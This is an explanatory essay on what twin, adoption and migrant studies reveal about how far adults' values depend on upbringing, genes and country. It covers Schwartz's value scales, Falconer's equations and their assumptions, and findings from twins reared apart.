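# What adoption and migration studies reveal about how contingent adult values are

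## What it means for a value to be contingent, and how it can be measured

Studies of twins, adopted people and migrants provide most of the evidence on how much adults' values depend on the lives they happened to have. Plomin's *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023) dates the first twin and adoption studies of behaviour to the 1920s, when psychologists wanted to know how much heredity influenced scores on the new intelligence tests. Later researchers applied the same methods to personal values, and others compared migrants with the people they had left behind and the people they had joined.

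A person's value is contingent if she would have lacked it, or held it more or less strongly, had she lived a different life. For example, a woman of forty might care a great deal about security and tradition but little about novelty. She might have had different values if other parents had raised her, or if she had grown up in another country. How contingent a value is may depend on which change we consider, since it could vary a lot with the country and hardly at all with the parents. We hold her genes fixed in these comparisons because a woman with different genes would be a different person, much as her sister is.

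Researchers can't rerun a person's life to compare the values they hold now with those they would have held in different circumstances. In place of that comparison, researchers study people whose lives differ in one respect but are alike in others, and measure the differences between groups or the resemblance within pairs. The results describe averages and spreads in a population, and only indirectly any one person. Value learning (methods by which an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour or speech) faces the same gap, since its evidence comes from the one life each person led.

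### Values, attitudes and affiliations

A value is a broad goal or standard that a person treats as important across situations, such as equality or independence. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular matter, such as abortion or the minimum wage. In *Attitudes and Values*, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe attitudes as likes and dislikes of anything from a mosquito in the bedroom to capitalism. An affiliation is membership of or identification with a named group, such as a church or political party.

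People's values can differ from what their political positions or religious memberships suggest. Supporters of abortion access often cite freedom and opponents often cite the sanctity of life, but that doesn't mean either side is indifferent to the value the other cites. A person can also remain a church member for decades after religion has stopped guiding what she does.

Surveys often blur the distinction, which could mislead anyone studying migrants. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) discusses a four-item scale by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. The scale sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists", who put self-expression and quality of life first. One of the items is about fighting rising prices. When researchers replaced it with an item about creating jobs, the number of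 materialists changed substantially. The jobs item classifies more people as materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item does so when inflation is high. So a woman who moves from a country with high inflation to one without it might change category on this scale even if she still cares about the same things.

Schwartz himself measures the broad goals directly. He derives ten values from three requirements that he thinks every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of the group.

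| Value | What it aims at | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
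| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

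The four groups form two dimensions, with openness to change opposed to conservation and self-enhancement opposed to self-transcendence. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones across from each other. If the arrangement is right, an attitude that correlates most strongly with one value should have correlations with the others that fall off in both directions around the circle. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz gives an example from more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, who said how far they agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Those who agreed more tended to score lower on conformity and tradition and higher on hedonism and universalism. The circle can also help check claims about contingency. If a move abroad really weakens someone's attachment to tradition, her scores for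 stimulation and hedonism should rise somewhat. A change in her tradition score alone would look more like a change in how she read the questions.

Schwartz measures these values by giving respondents short portraits of other people and asking how much each portrait resembles them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) includes the portraits "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", for conformity, and "It is important to her to have a good time", for hedonism. Respondents choose one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The short version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, about two for each value. Its reliability (roughly, the agreement among the items that measure one value) averages 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Taken at face value, this means that over 40% of the differences in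 people's scores are noise. A longer revised version reaches 0.77.

Schwartz expects people everywhere to recognise all ten values, so contingency in his scheme mostly concerns how strongly a person holds each one. A woman raised in another country would still care about security, but more or less than she does now. The average effect of country may be modest. Hanel and colleagues report that people in most countries rank benevolence highest and power lowest, and that 80 to 94% of people across more than 70 countries give each of the ten values similar importance. But similar ratings of an abstract value can hide differences in how people understand and practise it. People in most countries rate equality as very important, yet actual equality between men and women varies greatly by country. When researchers asked people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for situations in which equality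 matters, only the Indians mentioned caste. Upbringing may affect what a person thinks equality requires more than whether she values it.

### Twins

Identical twins come from one fertilised egg and share practically all their genes. Fraternal twins, like other full siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary among people. Both kinds usually grow up with the same parents, in the same country, at the same time. Comparing the two kinds therefore varies genetic similarity while holding the home roughly constant.

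The standard analysis divides the differences among people into three parts. A is the part that goes with genes whose effects simply add up. C, from "common", is the shared environment: influences outside the genes that make people raised in the same home more alike. E is the non-shared environment, which covers everything else that makes them differ, including chance and measurement error. The three add up to 1. Write rMZ for the correlation between identical ("monozygotic") twins and rDZ for the correlation between fraternal ("dizygotic") twins. Identical twins share all of A and all of C, so rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves half of A, and the rest follows. Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, give the results as Falconer's equations:

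A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.25. On these figures, genes account for 40% of the differences among people (A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40), the shared home for 5% (C = 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05), and everything else for 55% (E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55).

Some of that 55% is measurement error, so it isn't the share of a person's values that luck and private experience decide. If the scale has a reliability of 0.57, twins whose real values matched perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.57, and E would be about 0.43 even though private experience had created no difference between them.

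The estimate of C is also fragile because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, each with its own sampling error. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath had 138 complete identical pairs and 261 complete fraternal pairs, and added the twins' parents to get more information from the sample. Without the parents, and with the correlations from the example, C would have a standard error of about 0.13. An estimate of 0.05 would then be compatible both with the home having no effect and with it accounting for almost a third of the differences.

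### Adopted people

Children usually get both their genes and their upbringing from the same parents, but adoption separates the two. Someone adopted at birth shares genes with her birth relatives and a home with her adoptive ones, so resemblance to her birth parents suggests the influence of genes, and resemblance to her adoptive parents suggests the influence of upbringing.

The most direct way to estimate C is to compare unrelated children adopted by the same parents. They share no more genes than any two strangers, so A doesn't contribute to their correlation. E doesn't either, by definition, so the correlation equals C. If such siblings correlate at 0.05 on a value, C is 0.05. Unlike a twin comparison, this requires no subtraction and no assumption about what fraction of their genes fraternal twins share. It's also more precise, because with 399 unrelated pairs, the total number of twin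 pairs in Kandler and colleagues' study, the standard error would be about 0.05 instead of 0.13.

Plomin describes how this comparison changed researchers' view of the home's effect on intelligence. Seven small studies of adoptive siblings gave an average correlation of 0.25, almost exactly the twin estimate of C. But in 1978, a study of 100 pairs found a correlation of −0.03. The earlier studies had tested children, while the siblings in the new one were 16 to 22. Two further studies of siblings past adolescence averaged −0.01. The home affected children's intelligence, but the effect faded as they grew up. Intelligence is not a value, but the lesson about age still applies, so we can learn little about how contingent adult values are from a study of ten-year-olds.

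According to *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences*, the adoption method requires that agencies did not match children to adoptive parents who resemble the birth parents, and that the birth parents did not influence the child before the adoption. Matching would make children resemble their adoptive parents for genetic reasons. Even when a child is adopted on the first day of life, the birth mother may have influenced it during pregnancy. *A Behavioral-Genetic Perspective on Children of Alcoholics* gives the example of a mother's drinking, which can make a child resemble her through its effects in the womb. Adoptive homes may also be unusually alike (range restriction), which would make the home look less important than it is. *Comparison of Adopted and Nonadopted Individuals Reveals Gene–Environment Interplay for Education* raises this possibility for schooling.

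Data on adoptive relatives can expose mistakes that data on blood relatives alone would not reveal, however many were studied. *Beyond additive genetic effects* reports that a model attributing all family resemblance in school performance to genes explains 98.8% of the variation in correlations between Norwegian relatives when everyone in the data is a blood relative. Adding twelve correlations between relatives with no blood tie cuts that to 87.3%. Close relatives share more of their surroundings as well as more of their genes, so a genetic model can attribute the effects of shared surroundings to genes.

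### Migrants

A woman who emigrates at thirty has the same genes and childhood as before, but her surroundings change. Researchers compare people like her with those who stayed in the old country and with natives of the new one. Her children born after the move allow a different comparison, because their parents come from the old country while their schools and friends are from the new one.

Schwartz counts immigration, along with trauma and relations with parents, among the personal experiences that affect value priorities. In his account, people generally come to care more about values their circumstances let them pursue and less about those their circumstances block. Security and power are exceptions, because hardship makes them more important to people. So people who move from a poor and dangerous place to a rich and safe one should come to value security less and self-direction more.

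Suppose the importance people place on tradition averages 4.0 in the country of origin, 3.0 in the country of residence, and 3.6 among immigrants. The immigrants' average is 40% of the way from the first country's to the second's. This difference could reflect acculturation, meaning change through contact with the new society, but it could also arise because people choose whether to emigrate, and those who care less about tradition may be more willing to leave. If the emigrants already averaged 3.6 when they left, the move didn't change their average. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey of the three groups. They need measurements from before the move, or some arrangement in which chance decides who goes.

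### When the twin assumptions fail

The twin formulas rest on assumptions, and breaking each one pushes the estimates in a known direction.

The most disputed assumption is that the two kinds of twin have equally similar environments. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike simply because they are identical, rMZ is too high, which raises A and lowers C. Suppose such treatment had added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the worked example. Without it, the figures would have been A = 0.30, C = 0.10 and E = 0.60, so the formulas would have overstated the effect of genes by a third and halved that of the home. *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* explains that similar treatment doesn't violate the assumption if the twins' own genes bring it about. If two wilful children both provoke strict parenting, the effect of the strictness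 belongs in A. The essay *Heritability* cites a partial test, which uses twins whose parents were wrong about whether the twins were identical. The results suggest that the assumption is at least reasonable, though the essay quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer advising against obsessing over the second decimal place.

The formulas also assume random mating. When people marry others like themselves, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which raises rDZ and makes the formulas overestimate the effect of the home and underestimate that of genes. If fraternal twins shared 60% instead of 50%, true values of A = 0.40 and C = 0.05 would appear as 0.32 and 0.13. This assumption matters particularly for values because people choose spouses partly on them. Kandler and colleagues cite evidence that husbands and wives resemble each other at least moderately in tradition and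 conformity but hardly at all in power and achievement. If a twin study finds a bigger effect of the home on tradition than on power, the difference may partly reflect the parents' choice of spouse.

The formulas also assume that the effects of genes add up. Some genes matter only in combination, and identical twins share every combination while fraternal twins share few. That lowers rDZ relative to rMZ, which inflates A and shrinks C, sometimes to below zero. Dominance is one type of combined effect, and fraternal twins share a quarter of it. Suppose additive effects account for 0.20 of the differences, dominance for 0.15, and the home for 0.10. The correlations would be 0.45 and about 0.24, nearly the same as in the worked example, and the formulas would estimate the home's share at 0.025. So when correlations are like those in the worked example, the home's influence could be two or even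 four times what the formulas estimate.

Another complication is gene–environment correlation, the tendency of people with certain genes to be found in certain environments. Devout parents may pass on genes that incline a child to religion and also take the child to church every week. In twin data, this raises C, the estimated effect of the shared environment. Adoption breaks the connection because adoptive parents raise the child without passing on their genes.

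These errors can offset one another, because marriage between like-minded people raises the estimate of C while combined gene effects lower it. Two correlations are not enough to work out the net error. *Heritability* recommends estimating the effect of the home from adoption studies where they exist, which seems right if the adoptive homes are varied enough.

### What heritability leaves out

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in one population that is associated with their genetic differences, and A is its usual estimate. A heritability of 0.40 for tradition does not mean that 40% of the woman's attachment to tradition came from her genes, or that this part cannot change.

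*Heritability* explains the concept by imagining a world in which everyone has the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less, so its heritability is high. Native languages would vary exactly as much as now, so their heritability is zero. The number of arms people have would vary almost as much as now, because most of the variation comes from accidents, so its heritability is low even though genes cause people to grow arms. A person's native language depends entirely on where and with whom she grew up, yet at forty she could hardly lose it. Some values may likewise be wholly contingent and still quite fixed.

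A trait can also be heritable and still depend on how society treats people. The same essay repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises and neglects red-haired children. Genes for red hair would be associated with low test scores there, and a twin study would count the effect as genetic, even though kinder treatment could remove it. Some of the heritability of security might likewise come from how adults treat timid children. Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to estimate heritability* that an estimate applies to the population studied and may not hold in another place or time. Calculating how far one person's values could have varied requires the spread of scores as well as the shares of variance.

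Correlations also don't measure changes in the average. If adoption moved every child in a study from a devout home to a secular one, and all of them became less religious by the same amount, the correlation between adoptive siblings would not change. Something like this may have happened with other traits. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, a Swedish register study, compares adopted people with biological siblings who were not adopted, which is about as close as researchers can get to observing the same person in two homes. The adopted siblings had fewer criminal convictions, more education and higher general intelligence. This is compatible with Plomin's near-zero correlations between grown adoptive siblings, because moving from the birth home to an adoptive home can affect a trait even if the differences among adoptive homes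 do not. However, these outcomes are not values, and part of the advantage may come from which child the parents gave up or where the authorities placed that child.

Country is the largest thing that an ordinary twin study leaves out. Røysamb and colleagues show how much this can matter by simulating twins in 157 countries, using real national averages for well-being. Inside each country they set heritability at 0.38 and the shared environment at zero. When they pooled the countries, the identical twins correlated at 0.50 and the fraternal twins at 0.34, which by the formulas gives A = 0.32 and C = 0.18. The simulation can't show why countries differ, because both twins of every pair live in the same country and any national difference is therefore counted in C, whatever its cause. National averages probably differ less for Schwartz's values than for well-being, if Hanel and colleagues are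 right about how similar countries are, but the arithmetic holds for any trait. A twin study of Swedes compares people who nearly all grew up in Sweden, so A, C and E don't include any effect that growing up there had on all of them alike.

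## Twins raised together: which values run with genes and which with the home

Twin studies of values consistently find that identical twins usually resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, and that even identical twins differ a great deal. Their findings on which values are heritable are much less consistent. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), Twito and Knafo-Noam's review of all the published twin studies of values, sorts the results by Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

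A range that wide isn't much help with any single value, and its lower end is misleading. In a sample of a few hundred pairs, a true heritability of 10% will rarely produce a significant estimate, so a list of significant estimates omits most of the low ones.

### Ten values in two samples

Researchers in Australia gave 690 twins aged 18 to 33 a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The table compares the Australian estimates with those of Kandler and colleagues for German twins aged 7 to 11, who answered a shorter version without the universalism and tradition items. The figures are percentages of the differences among people. The non-shared environment accounts for nearly all of the rest.

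| Value | Genes, Australian adults | Shared environment, Australian adults | Genes, German children | Shared environment, German children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 15 | 14 | 39 | 1 |
| Stimulation | 19 | 0 | 23 | 9 |
| Hedonism | 18 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Achievement | 0 | 14 | 47 | 0 |
| Power | 11 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| Security | 31 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Conformity | 38 | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Tradition | 38 | 15 | – | – |
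| Benevolence | 28 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| Universalism | 33 | 2 | – | – |

Nine of the ten values had some genetic component among the Australians. Achievement had none, and *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) identifies it as the only exception in the earlier studies it reviews. Yet achievement was the most heritable value among the German children. Security was 31% heritable among the adults but showed no heritability among the children.

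Age might explain some of this, but chance could explain most of it. The Australian sample had only 133 identical and 138 fraternal pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the heritability of power ran from 0 to 39%. Only benevolence, tradition and conformity had intervals that excluded zero. The two samples' averages are much closer than their estimates for individual values. Genes account for an average of 23% of the variation and the shared environment for 6% across the ten Australian values, compared with 26% and 8% across the eight German ones. So the home seems to account for little of the difference in broad values, but these samples can't establish that it matters more for power than for stimulation.

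Tradition may be a partial exception. The correlation for tradition was 0.52 among the Australian identical twins and 0.34 among the fraternal twins, the highest for any value in each group. The estimate that the shared environment explains 15% of the variation is very uncertain (the interval reaches 46%), but tradition is the value closest to religion, and the home matters more for religion.

Two other studies of children give a similar picture for the higher-order groups. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11. Uzefovsky and colleagues give the heritabilities from that study as 28 to 55% for Schwartz's two dimensions, with the non-shared environment explaining the rest. The study may not be independent of Kandler and colleagues' study, because the children match in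 age and nationality and Spinath worked on both.

Uzefovsky and colleagues tested 174 pairs of Israeli seven-year-old twins, who sorted 20 cartoon stickers by how important each pictured goal was to them. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in self-transcendence, 47% in self-enhancement and 31% in conservation. For openness to change, they found no genetic effect, and the shared environment accounted for 19% of the differences. With only 62 identical pairs, however, the standard error of that 19% would be about 22 percentage points under Falconer's equations.

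### What the parents' answers add

Parents and children tend to have similar values, but the similarity alone doesn't show how it arose. In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, researchers surveyed 1,905 students at an Australian university and about 4,000 of their relatives and friends. The results were consistent with both cultural transmission and biological inheritance. Kandler and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving the same questionnaire to the twins, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers.

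On the dimension from self-enhancement to self-transcendence, the identical twins correlated at 0.45 and the fraternal twins at about 0.22. Doubling the gap gives the share of the variation due to genes, roughly 0.45. A parent passes on half of her genes, so if only genes made parents and children alike, they should correlate at about half of 0.45, or 0.23. If parents also taught their values to their children, the correlation should be higher. It averaged about 0.16, which is less than genes alone would produce, so teaching isn't needed to explain any of the resemblance.

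The fraternal twins were also somewhat more alike than parent and child. Shared friends and schools could explain this, and so could genetic dominance, whose effects siblings can share but a parent and child can't. The researchers couldn't estimate both at once with this design, so they tried each in turn.

Their full model fits all the family correlations together and allows for similarity between spouses. In it, the correlation between mother and child is

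½a²(1 + μ) + m + μf

Here a² is the share of variance from additive genes, μ is the correlation between the parents, and m and f are the direct effects of the mother's and the father's values on the child. The last term is needed because a mother who cares about security tends to have a husband who does too, and he also influences the child.

On average across the eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences among the children and the non-shared environment for 65%. Surroundings that siblings share independently of their parents' values accounted for 7%, and direct transmission from parents for 1%. After a correction for measurement error, the genetic share rose to 37% and the non-shared share fell to 50%, but direct transmission stayed at 1%. Kandler and colleagues conclude that they found no evidence that parents influence how similar family members' values are, except through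 genes.

That 1% may understate parents' influence, because shares of variance depend on the squares of effects. Security is the clearest case. The estimated effects of 0.10 for mothers and 0.13 for fathers together accounted for only 4% of the variance. But if both parents scored one standard deviation above average, the child's expected score would rise by 0.23 standard deviations (0.10 + 0.13). That shift, which is small but not negligible, is the relevant figure for asking how a child would have turned out with different parents.

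The calculation also assumes that the same genes affect values at nine and at forty, which may not be true. If the genetic influences at the two ages correlated at only 0.5, genes would produce a parent-child correlation of about 0.11 instead of 0.23. About 0.05 of the observed 0.16 would then need another explanation, and teaching is an obvious candidate. Parents may also teach values that differ from their own, or parents throughout a society may teach much the same values. Both generations in this study rated power lowest and benevolence at or near the top (the children put hedonism slightly above it), and correlations within families can't show whether parents contributed to this shared ranking.

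The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* raises the more general objection that, in some models of family resemblance, cultural transmission can mimic additive genes exactly. Researchers need data on separated families, such as adoptive ones, to tell the two apart.

Parental influence does appear in a larger German study of political attitudes. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) analysed 1,440 families from TwinLife, a panel of twins and their relatives sampled from population registers. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and convention, measured with items such as "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy among groups. Parents influenced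 their children's authoritarianism by non-genetic routes, but the researchers found no significant effect of this kind on social dominance orientation. After correction for measurement error, another 17% of the differences in authoritarianism came from gene–environment correlation, since authoritarian parents tend to provide both genes and a home that encourage it.

Authoritarianism has a lot in common with conformity and security, so it is odd that the children's study found no parental effect on conformity. The bigger sample may have had a better chance of detecting one. Or perhaps parents can more easily pass on the opinion that people should obey than make a child want to obey.

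### After the children leave home

The same German panel suggests that family influence on politics weakens as people grow up. Hufer, Kornadt and colleagues (2020) compared adolescents with young adults in *Genetic and environmental variation in political orientation in adolescence and early adulthood*. An earlier presentation of their research, *Genetic and environmental effects on political preferences and party identification*, describes 4,097 twins aged 17 and 23 who said how close they felt to each of eight German parties, which the researchers arranged from left to right. Genetic effects were larger in the older group. Shared environmental effects were small and tended to shrink with age, though direct parental effects were still significant in the study as a whole.

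*Not by Twins Alone*, by Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, describes a sharper change in a panel of young twins surveyed about politics every two years. Throughout adolescence, identical twins' political attitudes were no more alike than fraternal twins'. A difference emerged only after the twins had left their parents' home.

Religiousness changes in a similar way. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study of 273 pairs of male twins, with an average age of 33, who rated how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Between the earlier period and the present, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for identical twins and from 0.59 to 0.42 for fraternal twins. By Falconer's equations, the share of variation in religiousness due to the shared home fell from 49% to 22%, while the share due to genes rose from 20% to 40%. In the researchers' own model,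 the genetic share rose from 12% to 44%.

The men were recalling their childhoods, though, and two brothers may well remember the same Sundays in church without having been equally devout. Uzefovsky and colleagues followed young people over time and found a smaller decline in the influence of the shared environment, from 44% of the differences in religious values in adolescence to 37% in young adulthood, while heritability rose from 29% to 41%. The shared environment's 37% is still several times its average share for Schwartz's values.

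Genes matter more once people leave home because they then choose more of their surroundings. While children live with their parents, the parents decide whether the family goes to church and which newspaper it reads. Afterwards each twin chooses her own friends, reading and partner. Identical twins have the same genetic inclinations, so they tend to choose more alike than fraternal twins do. Identical pairs therefore become more similar relative to fraternal pairs, even if no gene starts to act at eighteen. The twin formulas count the result as genetic, although the twins may have got their values from friends and newspapers. A value that becomes more heritable in this way still depends on what the society offers people to choose from.

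The TwinLife data on authoritarianism don't fit this account. Kandler and colleagues predicted that genetic differences would grow across groups aged about 15, 21 and 27 and that gene–environment correlation would shrink, but neither changed significantly. Instead, the influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings was negligible at 15 but significant in the adults. The researchers suggest that twins talk more about politics, with each other and with the same friends, once they are old enough to vote. The three groups were born in different years, so the difference could also reflect the times in which they grew up. But *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024) likewise attributes changes in social ideology over time to the shared environment alone. If adult twins persuade each other, part of what a twin study counts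 as the effect of the home is the effect of having a twin, which doesn't apply to most people.

### Belonging to a party or a church

The home matters more for which group people belong to than for how strongly they feel about it. Hatemi and colleagues report that earlier twin research found genes to have only a modest effect on which party Americans identify with, but a strong effect on how attached they are to it. A woman raised by Democrats might have been a Republican if Republicans had raised her, but her genes would have more to do with how loyal she was to either party.

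Religion seems to show a similar split between genes and home. In one group of twins with an average age of just under 18, identical and fraternal pairs were equally and highly alike on questions about religious affiliation, upbringing and participation. Genes can therefore explain hardly any of the differences in their answers, whereas they account for about 40% of the differences in how religious the adult men were. The comparison isn't clean, because many of the teenagers probably still lived with their parents, and the questions mixed membership with attendance. Still, children usually get the church their family already has.

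The influence of the home varies more across attitudes to particular issues. Hatemi and colleagues used a survey of about 30,000 American twins and relatives, who answered "agree", "uncertain" or "disagree" to 28 short prompts such as "school prayer" and "foreign aid". Applying Falconer's equations to the correlations for women suggests that the shared environment explains 44% of the variation in attitudes to abortion, 38% for gay rights and 30% for unmarried couples living together, but only 10% for immigration and roughly zero for foreign aid. The contrast is less clear for men. So the home seems to have its largest effect on attitudes close to religion and sexual morality.

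Genes must affect such attitudes indirectly, because nuclear power and school busing have been political issues for only a generation or two, far too short a time for genes specific to them to evolve. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes affect more general tendencies, such as sensitivity to threat or wariness of outsiders, and that how a society frames an issue determines which of these tendencies influence opinions on it. The same genes could therefore go with different opinions in another country. Hatemi and McDermott, in *The genetics of politics*, similarly describe a growing recognition that genes and environment depend on each other in shaping political behaviour.

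### Like-minded parents

People also tend to choose partners who share their religion and politics, which could lead twin studies to overestimate the home's influence on these attitudes. In the authoritarianism study, Kandler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values.

When partners have similar attitudes, twin formulas can underestimate the influence of genes and overestimate that of the home. Suppose partners correlate at 0.58 on an attitude that has a heritability of 0.40 and that the home doesn't influence. If couples have matched on that attitude for generations, the relevant genes of husband and wife correlate at about 0.23 (0.58 × 0.40). Their fraternal twins share about 62% of those genes instead of 50%, and correlate at about 0.25 on the attitude instead of 0.20. Identical twins still correlate at 0.40, so the formulas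 would give estimates of 0.30 for genes and 0.10 for the home, instead of 0.40 and zero.

The same calculation gives a rough limit on how much of the home's apparent effect could actually be genetic. On abortion, the American identical twin sisters correlated at 0.68. Even if genes accounted for all of that, a correlation of 0.58 between partners would create an apparent home effect of only about 0.27. The formulas give 0.44, so the home's influence on attitudes to abortion looks fairly secure. For school prayer, the limit is 0.25 and the formulas give 0.26, so nearly all of the apparent effect could be genetic.

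This correction applies only if people choose partners for the attitude itself or for something genetically related to it. Couples who become more alike after they meet, or who meet because they come from the same social class, needn't have similar genes. *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* supports the idea that people choose partners in this way. Partners in that study appeared to have similar political attitudes from the start of the relationship, the similarity remained stable, and shared demographic traits didn't fully account for it.

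When Hatemi and colleagues added parents and non-twin siblings to the American twin data and allowed for spouse similarity, genes accounted for an even larger share of the differences in most attitudes than in twin-only studies. Part of the increase probably came from correcting for measurement error, which the researchers could separate from the non-shared environment because some of the twins had answered the same questions again about two years later. In an earlier German sample that Kandler, Instinske and Bell describe, allowing for spouse similarity reduced the estimated shared influences on authoritarianism and social dominance. Most of the remaining shared influence came from within the twins' own generation, such as from friends they had in common, rather than from their parents.

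## Identical twins raised apart, some of them in different countries

Identical twins raised apart let researchers measure genetic influence more directly than twins raised together, because they have the same genes but different homes. They also come closer to showing one person with two upbringings than the Swedish adoption records do, since those records compare siblings who share only about half their genes. A few of the twin pairs grew up in different countries.

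### Measuring heritability without subtraction

Identical twins raised together correlate at A + C, the genetic share plus the share due to the home. If they grew up in unrelated homes, their correlation equals A alone, so a correlation of 0.40 on some value means that its heritability is 40%. This figure includes the effects of genes that matter only in combination, which distort the formulas for twins raised together. Fifty separated identical pairs would give a standard error of about 0.12, while Falconer's equations would require more than 400 identical and 400 fraternal pairs for the same precision.

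These conclusions hold only if the twins parted early, had little contact afterward, and grew up in homes no more alike than homes picked at random. The researchers must also have been as likely to find dissimilar pairs as similar ones. Even then, the twins shared a womb, so some of their resemblance may come from conditions before birth.

The correlation also includes effects genes have through people's surroundings. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990), a report on more than 100 sets of separated twins and triplets, suggests that genes act largely in this way, "by influencing the effective environment of the developing child". These effects count as genetic, as they do in studies of twins raised together.

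### Religion and authority in the Minnesota study

That report came from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard began it in 1979, after inviting the newly reunited identical twins Jim Lewis and Jim Springer to his laboratory. Segal (2017), who worked on the study for nine years, writes in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* that Bouchard's group had tested 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs by 1999. Each pair spent about a week taking psychological and medical tests.

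Identical twins raised apart were about as similar in social attitudes as identical twins raised together. If the conditions above hold, the difference between the two correlations equals C, so the home has little lasting effect on such attitudes. For personality, Segal reports a median correlation across 11 scales of 0.49 for identical twins raised apart and 0.51 for those raised together, which puts the home's contribution at 0.02.

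In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values* (1990), Waller and colleagues gave five scales on religion to 53 identical and 31 fraternal twin pairs raised apart. The scales included one for religious values and one for fundamentalism. Two others, on religious interests in leisure and in work, also went to 458 identical and 363 fraternal pairs raised together. Genes accounted for about 50% of the differences between people on all five scales.

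*Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness* (1999), a later paper from the same study by Bouchard, McGue and colleagues, has less clear-cut results. It distinguishes people who live their religion from people who use it. One item on the intrinsic scale is "My whole approach to life is based on my religion", while one on the extrinsic scale is about going to a place of worship to see friends. Intrinsic scores correlated at 0.37 in 35 pairs of identical twins raised apart and at 0.20 in 37 pairs of fraternal twins raised apart, close to the two-to-one ratio that additive genetic effects would produce. Using a model, the researchers estimated heritability at 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 64%.

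On the extrinsic scale, however, the fraternal twins were more alike than the identical twins (0.38 against 0.24). Genes can't produce that pattern except by chance, yet the model still gave a heritability of 39%, because it assumed that only genes could make separated twins alike. The alternative model assumed that separated twins resemble each other no more than strangers do. Bouchard and colleagues call the genetic result for this scale tentative at best.

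*Authoritarianism revisited* (McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues, 1999), the main evidence on politics, measured right-wing authoritarianism in 39 identical and 38 fraternal pairs raised apart, and in 423 identical and 434 fraternal pairs raised together. Genes accounted for about 50% of the differences and the non-shared environment for 35%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining 15% or so came from the home or from parents marrying people like themselves.

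McCourt and colleagues also asked the separated twins what their childhood homes had been like. The answers were associated with authoritarianism among twins raised by biological relatives, but not among those raised in adoptive families. Bouchard and colleagues found much the same for religion. The emphasis a home had placed on morality and religion correlated at 0.53 with intrinsic religiousness in people raised by biological relatives, but at only 0.10 in those raised by unrelated people. Much of the apparent effect of a devout home may therefore come from the parents' genes, though the correlation may also be lower for adoptive homes because they varied less.

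One result is strong evidence the other way. Bouchard and colleagues report that the psychologist Bob Altemeyer, who devised the authoritarianism scale, found a correlation of 0.55 between 75 adoptive parents and their children. With that many pairs the standard error is about 0.08, so chance can't explain the result. If it held generally, a parent's authoritarianism would predict about 30% of the variation in authoritarianism among adopted children. Bouchard and colleagues wanted to see the result repeated in an older sample, since fraternal twins' attitudes become much less alike after they leave home. That is reasonable, but a weaker correlation in older adoptees would mean that the effect was real but temporary.

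### How separate the twins were

Critics have long suspected that twins raised apart resemble each other because they spent too much time together. The 35 identical pairs in the religion study spent an average of 151 days together before they were separated. The standard deviation was 244 days, so a few pairs must have been separated much later. The twins then lived apart for an average of almost 35 years, but their total time in contact averaged 68 weeks, most of it after the separation.

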